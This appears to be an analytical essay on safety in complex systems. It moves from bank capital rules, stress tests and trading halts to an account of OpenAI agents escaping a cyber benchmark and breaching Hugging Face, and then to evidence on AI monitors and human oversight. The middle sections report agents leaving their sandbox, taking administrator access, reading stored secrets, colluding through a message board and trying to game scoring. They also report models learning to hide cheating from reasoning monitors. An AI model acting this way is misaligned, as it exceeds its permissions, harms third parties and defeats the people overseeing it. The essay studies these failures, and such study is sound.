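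The United States is still finishing its version. In March 2026 its regulators proposed to abolish the model-based calculation that the largest banks must make alongside the standard one, so that each bank would make a single risk-based calculation using weights set by regulators. The proposals run to more than 1,500 pages, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. They would reduce required capital by up to an estimated 4.8 per cent at the largest banks and 7.8 per cent at community banks. A 2023 proposal would have raised the requirement for large banks by as much as 20 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). The same article reported in early December that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the new rules by the end of the year.

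Regulators have already loosened the leverage ratio for the largest American banks. They said the ratio had discouraged banks from trading in government bonds and should be a backstop instead of the main constraint. Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026) reports that required capital falls by less than 2 per cent for parent companies and by more for some of their subsidiaries. Critics wanted to keep capital requirements higher after the bank failures of 2023.

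Regulators who choose a simple rule must still decide how strict to make it. Haldane and Madouros calculated that large banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7 per cent to guard against failure in 2008, and that a threshold of about 4 per cent would have produced the fewest errors in separating banks that failed from those that survived. Basel III set the minimum at 3 per cent. Abolishing banks' internal risk models removes one reason for a strong backstop, but another remains because regulators can also choose the wrong risk weights, as they did for mortgage securities before the crisis.

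### Showing the public how banks would cope

In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession. Publishing the results shows investors and depositors the bank's weaknesses. In the first American stress test, in 2009, the Federal Reserve reported that ten of the 19 largest banks needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. Stavros Peristiani and colleagues at the New York Fed found that investors had already worked out which banks needed more capital, but not how much. Share prices fell further for banks whose shortfalls were larger than investors had expected.

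The American test probably calmed markets because the government had also promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it. The European tests show the risk of publishing results without a credible examination. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July 2010, four months before the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and had to be broken up that October.

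In the latest American stress test, all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital in a scenario with 10 per cent unemployment and $708 billion in loan losses, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Interest rates fell in the scenario, so a good result is little evidence that a bank would cope with the rising rates that ruined Silicon Valley Bank. The results did not change any bank's capital requirements, which the Fed has frozen until 2027 so that the public can first comment on its models.

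This is a different kind of transparency, because the banks have the most interest in the models. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 to invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, said they would seriously weaken the test and leave it without credibility, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

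Publishing a model lets outsiders find its mistakes. But if the model underestimates losses on one type of loan, every bank that studies it has a reason to make more of those loans, and many banks could then suffer the same losses together. The Fed could reduce this danger by publishing full details of each test afterwards and keeping part of the next scenario unpredictable. In a small step in that direction, it will test banks with large trading businesses against two different market shocks each year and count the worse result.

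Disclosure can also fail to prompt action until it is too late. Silicon Valley Bank's losses were in its published accounts for months, but most depositors did not react. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. If investors had acted on the same information a year earlier, the bank could have repaired its finances in an orderly way, but by March depositors had no reason to wait.

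### Pauses in trading

Financial markets can also add slack directly by halting trading. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. According to the regulators' joint report, a fund company had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The program tied its rate of selling to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. American prosecutors later also blamed a British trader, Navinder Sarao, for placing large orders he intended to cancel.

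At 2.45 p.m. the futures exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause broke a feedback loop between machines, though it gave people almost no time to think. Buyers returned and the contract's price began to recover. The pause did not protect the linked market in individual shares, where many traders had withdrawn and some shares briefly sold for a penny. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far too fast.

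A trading pause adds a part to the system that interacts with the others. On 24 August 2015 the new rules triggered nearly 1,300 halts. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and traders found it harder to price a fund when some of its shares had stopped trading. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt and abandoned it within a week. Investors apparently rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, which made a halt more likely.

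Knight Capital, an American trading firm, needed a limit on its own software. On 1 August 2012 it began using new code, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, which was still on that server. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm's system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million and soon had to sell itself to a rival.

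Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. Market-wide safeguards did little because most of the affected shares did not move far enough to trigger a pause. Deleting the obsolete function years earlier would have prevented the accident. An automatic cut-off tied to the firm's total exposure would have limited the loss even if nobody had read the emails or understood the fault.

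## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents left OpenAI's test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, files or code. Unlike the staff at Knight Capital, who did not act on the 97 emails about the fault that ruined the firm, OpenAI's staff had investigated the alerts that preceded the accident. They understood part of what was happening but let the tests continue.

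The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses for customers, to find the limit of what its models could do. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

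### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, together with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They describe the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training left messages for each other on a shared service and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
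| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 and 5 July | Heavy use by the agents knocked out the service | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed on a rebuilt service | The leaders of the response did not grasp the importance of the message board |
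| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody knew |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Nobody had connected the intrusion with OpenAI's tests |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led staff to stop the tests and investigate | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the message board or of the significance of the agents' messages. But on-call staff had identified the board only eight days earlier. Some of the people who respond to incidents therefore already had the information, as did the team that had noticed the behaviour in May.

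OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have had a sensible reason. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so an alert about hacking during a run could easily look like the test working as intended. It would help to know how many similar alerts they had investigated and found harmless. Still, this alert had led them to discover that agents meant to work alone were communicating, which was a specific and surprising fact.

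The decision to resume on 7 July probably mattered more than the advice of 27 June. Stopping the June run would not have prevented the breach if OpenAI had later started another under the same conditions. After the outage, responders revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw that had given them control and reported it to the software's developer. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the messages. The responders repaired that flaw competently, but the agents were still looking for others. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and that afternoon they started another message board.

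Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible when it first announced the intrusion, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026). OpenAI's investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The companies could link the intrusion to OpenAI's agents within a day or so partly because Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

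OpenAI's technical report says the missed signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary says they "should have".

### One service and one credential

OpenAI had intended each agent to work in its own container, a sealed-off computing environment, without access to the other agents. But many of these workloads used the same service to download software packages, and OpenAI had given them the same credential for it. The service had limited internet access to fetch the packages. It therefore connected the agents to each other and to the outside world, although it wasn't designed to do either. Like the sensor on the 737 MAX, it was a shared component of the kind Perrow warned about.

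The shared service also removed slack. If the agents had been properly isolated, an agent that found a weakness could have used it only until its own run ended. The message board let other agents use the same discovery within minutes or hours. In under 13 hours at Hugging Face, the agents went from controlling a single component to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

OpenAI responded much more slowly. On 19 July the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

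Training and testing were also connected. The research model was in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI thinks this probably made it more obvious to the agents during the tests that they could use the service as a message board. Deleting the messages did not remove what the model had already learned. Material left behind by earlier agents also connected different models. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found some of this material and used it to regain administrator access.

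### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board.

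About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved ran on the research model. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks by agreeing to experiments meant to gain information for the group. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

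METR concludes, contrary to a common account, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, but within hours of starting the board they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, and so believed that the scoring program would check how they got an answer. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions, and *Deviant Machines* describes the motive as still contested.

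OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers. An agent that submitted its improperly obtained answer would have passed, so the attack could not have improved anyone's score. In Leveson's terms, the agents' process model of the scoring program was mistaken, and so was the process model that OpenAI's response leaders had of the agents.

The review provides valuable evidence about the agents but little about OpenAI as an organisation. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. They therefore did not examine the observations in May and had almost no material on the June alert. The agreed questions also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The timeline of who knew what, which matters most for comparing this case with Three Mile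 Island or Washington, therefore relies on OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its text notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. It admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

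Another weakness is that the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because they had too much material to read themselves. They caught it making errors and sometimes adopting the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. The model may also have shared blind spots with the agents it was reviewing, which is Sagan's common-cause problem.

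A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the version of the review on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for the same kind of access and editorial independence as the NTSB has. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's report gives other companies a detailed account of the attack, but Forlini notes that it leaves out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which other laboratories would need to check whether their own tests invite the same behaviour.

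### Was it a normal accident?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) says that the breach was a normal accident. OpenAI's own description comes close to Perrow's definition of the term, since the company blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

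The interaction was strange. Some tasks had no proper solution, a published paper described a check that OpenAI did not run, and a service for downloading software let hundreds of agents confer about it. It is hard to imagine an engineer predicting that whole sequence. Each part was also ordinary on its own, since companies commonly use shared package services and benchmarks often contain faulty questions.

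The impossible tasks appear to have been especially important. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

But much of the interaction happened before July. Agents found the shared service, left messages on it and reached the internet through it in May. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a later experiment in which agents that could not finish their tasks again asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them. The experiment could not test whether they would escape, but it suggests that the first step was not chance. Downer argues that the combination behind a true normal accident is unlikely to recur, but OpenAI's agents had a new message board within three days of losing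 the old one.

People outside OpenAI had also anticipated the general problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research group, ran exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at an AI laboratory. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what the models could do. This general warning is less useful than Dunn's memo about the reactor because it does not identify which connection to cut. The observation of 27 June was much closer to Dunn's memo.

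OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training went on. Nobody intended this, but it was not a chance event, because OpenAI's own training had strengthened the behaviour.

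The failures Perrow describes coincide by chance, but these agents were searching for ways through, which can make multiple safeguards much less protective. Suppose two independent barriers each give way to one attempt in 1,000. Both will fail by chance on the same attempt about once in a million attempts. But if agents can keep the first success and build on it, they need on average about 1,000 attempts to pass each barrier, or 2,000 in total.

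This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's lesson that when an organisation uses several independent controls, a group of agents must get around all of them simultaneously. That is true only if defenders close each gap before the agents can use it to attack the next control. Otherwise, an extra barrier adds to the agents' work instead of multiplying it. The numbers are invented, and real barriers vary in strength, but the agents did store partial discoveries and pass them on.

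On balance, the events of May fit Perrow's theory better than those of July. Staff could reasonably have been surprised when agents first used a package service as a meeting place. By 7 July some of them had seen it happen, and the agents had also taken control of the service. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* attributes the incident to governance instead. That seems more accurate for the decision to resume, though Perrow's theory explains well why one shared component could do so much damage.

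The Foundation for American Innovation's article argues that society should welcome accidents like this breach when people can understand them and learn from them. It compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that accidentally disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet. The worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time workers. By 2005, similar teams in many countries had learned to cooperate.

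This argument for learning is reasonable, but by Downer's reasoning it is stronger if the breach was not a normal accident. The article is also wrong that Perrow did not consider that people might prefer the occasional accident to an expensive redesign. He based his advice on which technologies to tolerate on that comparison.

### Had OpenAI come to accept the warnings?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. It identifies four mechanisms behind it and mentions the Hugging Face breach only briefly, as a sign that the concern is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI's timeline allows a closer test of the argument.

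The concept that best fits this case is structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of work keeps safety information from the people who could act on it, even if nobody hides anything. One team knew about the message board in May and the on-call staff knew in June, but the leaders of the July response apparently did not understand it.

The evidence for false assurance from past success is much weaker. The on-call staff may have thought the June run could continue because nothing terrible had come of the agents' earlier behaviour. But they may not have known about that behaviour, or may have considered it normal for a hacking test. NASA's managers had years of flights to get used to damaged O-rings, whereas only six weeks passed between the first observation and the decision to resume. The leaders who had not heard about the message board could not have grown used to it. Structural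 secrecy and false assurance can both exist in one company, but they are competing explanations of any one person's decision.

Barkett and colleagues also expect production pressure, where safety work gives way to the need to release products. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after discovering the break-in, which looks hasty, but the company does not mention a deadline in its account. The tests were themselves safety work, meant to show which safeguards a model would need.

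Their remaining mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, does not quite fit this breach. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an outside body had supervised tests on unreleased models, so there was little oversight to erode, unlike at Boeing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that even the European duty to report serious incidents may not have covered the research model, which was never on the market.

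The clearest drift in OpenAI's account happened during the model's training. Each time an agent went beyond its task and earned a reward, the next attempt became more likely. This is only an analogy to the drift Vaughan described, a change in how people judged a risk. But it suggests that a laboratory should watch for drift in its models' behaviour as well as in its staff's judgement.

Barkett and colleagues concede that they "cannot offer a smoking gun", because the conditions they describe would also appear in companies that are learning under difficult circumstances. OpenAI could probably settle the question for this case by releasing the staff messages from 27 June and from the days before 7 July. If people wrote that agents had done this before and it had been fine, that would be normalisation of deviance. If nobody mentioned the earlier events, the problem was communication, and the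 right remedy would be better records and clearer reporting lines.

### The repairs

OpenAI's repairs include both of the remedies that Perrow's theory sets against each other.

| Type | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | OpenAI removed the package service from the test environment, blocked ExploitGym and shut down the research model | Agents lose the meeting place they used |
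| Decoupling | High-risk tests run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls | A breach in one test should not spread to others or to the internet |
| Monitoring | AI monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests | Staff learn about misbehaviour sooner |
| Incident response | Clearer rules set out when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it | A warning is less likely to stay with one team |

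Simplification and decoupling would have helped in July even if nobody had understood the earlier warnings. But they are incomplete, because some tests still need material from the internet and can use a shared service that fetches or stores it. Agents had misused a service of that kind in May. OpenAI has since added more controls around the shared service, but many workloads still connect through it.

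The new response rules reverse the default that applied on 27 June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system detects a problem. On that schedule, the tests of 19 July would have stopped about an hour after the first alert, before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule resembles the one that lets a junior sailor halt flights on an aircraft carrier. It will work only if managers tolerate false alarms, including during the last tests before a product launch.

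OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not a fair test, because OpenAI studied this incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. A more informative test would have outsiders design new kinds of misbehaviour, without telling the people who run the monitors, and count how many the monitors catch.

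OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Kletz might have started with the tasks. If the test had contained no impossible ones, most of the agents on the message board would have had much less reason to go there. But testers need hard tasks to measure the most capable models, and they can't always tell a very hard task from an impossible one. A practical compromise would be to let an agent declare a task impossible, end its run and receive some credit if the task has never been solved.

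## Human and AI overseers of AI systems: when another check helps

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set AI monitors to watch its agents and gave its staff clearer rules for stopping them. Sagan warned that another check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. His warning applies to both the monitors and the staff, because they are redundant parts meant to catch errors made elsewhere. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often such checks fail in the same cases.

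### AI on Perrow's grid

Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems would be prone to normal accidents. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy placed AI on Perrow's grid. They rated the models of the time as complex, because nobody can predict what a large neural network will do with an unfamiliar input. They thought the coupling was still loose, since "few systems pipe models together", but they expected it to tighten.

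One of their examples complicates the case for simplicity. Older translation programs passed a sentence through several steps, such as labelling the parts of speech and then swapping the words, and engineers could check the output of each step. A single neural network now does the whole job, so the design has fewer parts, but engineers can no longer catch errors between steps. Kletz's translucent tank, by contrast, was both simpler and easier to see into.

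Bianchi and colleagues also wrote that AI systems could not yet start on tasks they weren't designed for. By July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack that nobody had assigned to them. Agents now act through tools and read each other's messages, so one agent's mistake or discovery can reach hundreds of others before a person looks at it.

Still, giving AI as a whole one position on the grid makes little sense, for the reason Leveson gave about whole industries. The same model is loosely coupled to the world when it drafts letters for someone to send, and tightly coupled to whatever systems it can access when it has an administrator's password. The company that deploys the model therefore controls much of the coupling. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening it with a confirmation screen for each operation, which helps only if the person confirming can recognise a bad one.

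### People checking machines

The main review of how well people and AI work together, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Whether combining people with AI improves accuracy seems to depend partly on which is better at the task alone. In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In another, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73 per cent of the time and people only 55 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. People who were good at the task seem to have known when to overrule the AI, while people who were bad at it seem to have overruled the AI when it was right. Combinations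 also tended to lose accuracy on decisions and do better at creating content, though few experiments tested creation. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer made no clear difference.

These experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly measured average accuracy, but people oversee an agent mainly to prevent a rare disaster. An overseer who blocks ten harmless actions for every harmful one would lower average accuracy but could still be worth having. The pattern is still discouraging, because it implies that people get worse at deciding when to step in as AI overtakes them at a task.

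*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people who only monitor an automated process become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and so did the safety driver, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they could barely control. A company can also claim that a person approves every decision without giving that person the time or information to refuse one.

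A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may adopt its mistake, and then the two checks are no longer independent. The reviewer could decide before seeing it, but that means doing the work twice, so it is practical only for a sample of cases or for the most dangerous actions.

### Machines checking machines

A large group of agents can write far more than people can read, so companies use other models to monitor the agents. The obvious way to make this monitoring more reliable is to take a vote among several models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, the models decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had given.

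Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail together. The measured correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this figure above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

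The nine-judge panel was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy should have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The panel was more accurate than its average member, at about 67.5 per cent, but only matched its best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 0.02 per cent for independent judges.

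Choosing models from different developers barely helped. Pairs from the same developer shared only slightly more errors than pairs from different developers, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a different set of ten judges, all with openly available weights, was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and varying the developer, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

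Many of the sentence pairs in Kohli's main test were ambiguous, which is a weakness but explains little of the result. If 45 of 100 readers chose another answer, nine models that agree with those 45 have hardly made a mistake. Even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of readers agreed, however, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes, and on a separate test with definite answers it was worth 2.0. Kohli estimates that ten human readers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, which favours people, although the same readers had supplied the answers.

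Two studies suggest that better models will not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Hard questions explained little of the trend.

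All of this evidence comes from questions with short answers, which is a different task from monitoring an agent's actions, such as deleting files. Models might share more or fewer errors when monitoring agents. Until someone measures this, a company has no good reason to treat three AI monitors as three independent barriers.

A different kind of check may help more than another model. A program can test whether code runs or whether a proof follows, and its failures have little to do with a language model's. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that such a check matters most when the vote is close, and mentions a system that used a logic-checking program whenever five models split three to two. Kohli's figures allow a rough estimate of what such a rule could achieve. The panel got about 280 of the 1,000 pairs wrong, and its members had disagreed on about 251 of those. A perfect second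 check on every disagreement would catch about 90 per cent of the errors, but it would have to examine 681 pairs. It would miss the 29 cases where all nine models agreed on the same wrong answer and an overseer would feel most confident.

### When more agents helped

Instead of voting, agents can divide the work or review each other's results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT compared single agents with four kinds of group. In independent groups, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised groups, one agent assigned the work and reviewed it. Decentralised groups debated among themselves, and hybrid groups had a coordinator and some direct discussion. The team tested 260 combinations of model, structure and type of task, and gave groups and single agents the same total computing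 budget.

| Type of task | Best kind of group, compared with one agent | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The percentages are relative changes in the success rate. In financial analysis, centralised groups cut the share of failed tasks from 65 to 37 per cent, because agents could search news and company filings at the same time. In Minecraft, independent groups raised the share of failed tasks from 43 to 83 per cent. One Minecraft task was to build a wall, which a single agent did in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the recipe was available instantly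 and every agent could already see the inventory. The group then spent much of its budget on messages.

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The comparison still favours having a reviewer, but it provides little evidence about voting because the independent groups didn't vote.

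Extra agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. If that holds for newer models, fewer tasks will benefit from a group as single agents improve. The fixed budget may explain part of this, since each agent in a group had fewer steps to work with. A company willing to pay more might get a better result. The software and command-line tests also used only 20 tasks each.

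Mert Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in groups of AI agents, in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts failures into 14 types, and its dataset covers 1,642 records from seven software frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an earlier count of about 200 records, in which 42 per cent of failures came from poor specification of tasks and roles, 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes, and 21 per cent from inadequate checking of the result. Most failures therefore began before the final check. A language model labelled the larger set of records, so those labels may contain the kind of shared errors that Kohli measured.

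Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Two cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrate this, and in both, several agents were in a position to catch the mistake. In one, agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

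MAST covers agents that share a coordinator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some new failures appear when agents work for different people and hold private information. For example, a team may never discover that another agent has an ability the team needs. Other failures, such as departing from the specified task, become more severe.

### Giving the overseer less to catch

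The simplest way to help an overseer is to limit what the agent can do. Permissions are the easiest limit to change because changing them doesn't require retraining the model. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that restricting which files and network connections its coding agent could reach had reduced requests for human approval by 84 per cent in its own use. If an agent would otherwise ask 200 times a day and a careful answer takes 30 seconds, the same reduction would cut the reviewer's work from 100 minutes to 16, which a person might do with care. Anthropic sells the product, and it counted requests rather than accidents, so the figure shows only that the reviewer has less to read. The drawback is that the agent can't finish a job that needs something outside the boundary, which gives users a reason to widen it.

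Narrower tasks help in a similar way, but giving each agent a narrow task does not narrow the system's task. The Minecraft groups gave every agent a tiny job, which created connections that the single agent did not need. In Perrow's terms, they had simpler parts but more complex interactions. A company that wants a simpler system has to reduce what the whole system does, and so automate less than it hoped.

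Another option is to use a model that people can understand directly. The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should do this for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque models. Her best-known example is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker keeps its workings secret. Both were wrong about a third of the time, but anyone can see that the simple rule uses age and sex, and can object to that.

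Her argument is strong for tables of data in which each column already means something, although building a good interpretable model takes time and expertise. It does not apply as easily to language. In November 2025 OpenAI researchers described small language models with most of their internal connections forced to zero. The parts responsible for a given simple behaviour were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar quality, which made them easier to trace. But the researchers estimated that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. For now, a company that wants an agent to write software can't choose an interpretable one that does the job nearly as well.

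### What a record can and cannot show

Transparency to overseers has a smaller downside because it doesn't limit what the agent can do. A log of an agent's actions is easy to keep, but somebody has to read it. Three reviewers could not read the 70,000 messages and files from OpenAI's message board themselves, so they relied on one of the models under investigation. Kroll and colleagues warn that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none because it gives the appearance of control. They prefer traceability, meaning that each record leads back to a decision and to the people responsible for reviewing it. Under that standard, a log of agents' messages would specify who must review it and at what point in the test.

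An overseer can learn more from a model's readable reasoning than from a log of its actions. Many current models write out their thinking before they act. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor that could read this text caught 95 per cent of a model's attempts to cheat on programming tasks, while one that saw only the actions and results caught 60 per cent. Reading the text also costs little. However, when the researchers trained the model to avoid thoughts that the monitor would flag, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A laboratory can therefore use the text as evidence only if it does not train the model to avoid such thoughts.

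A model's written reasoning can also leave things out, even when developers have not penalised the model for what it writes there. Anthropic researchers gave models questions with hints to the answer. When the hint changed the response, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Planning a long attack may need many written steps, which makes it harder to hide than using a hint, so written reasoning is probably more informative about the most dangerous behaviour. But an overseer learns less from finding nothing suspicious in it than from finding something.

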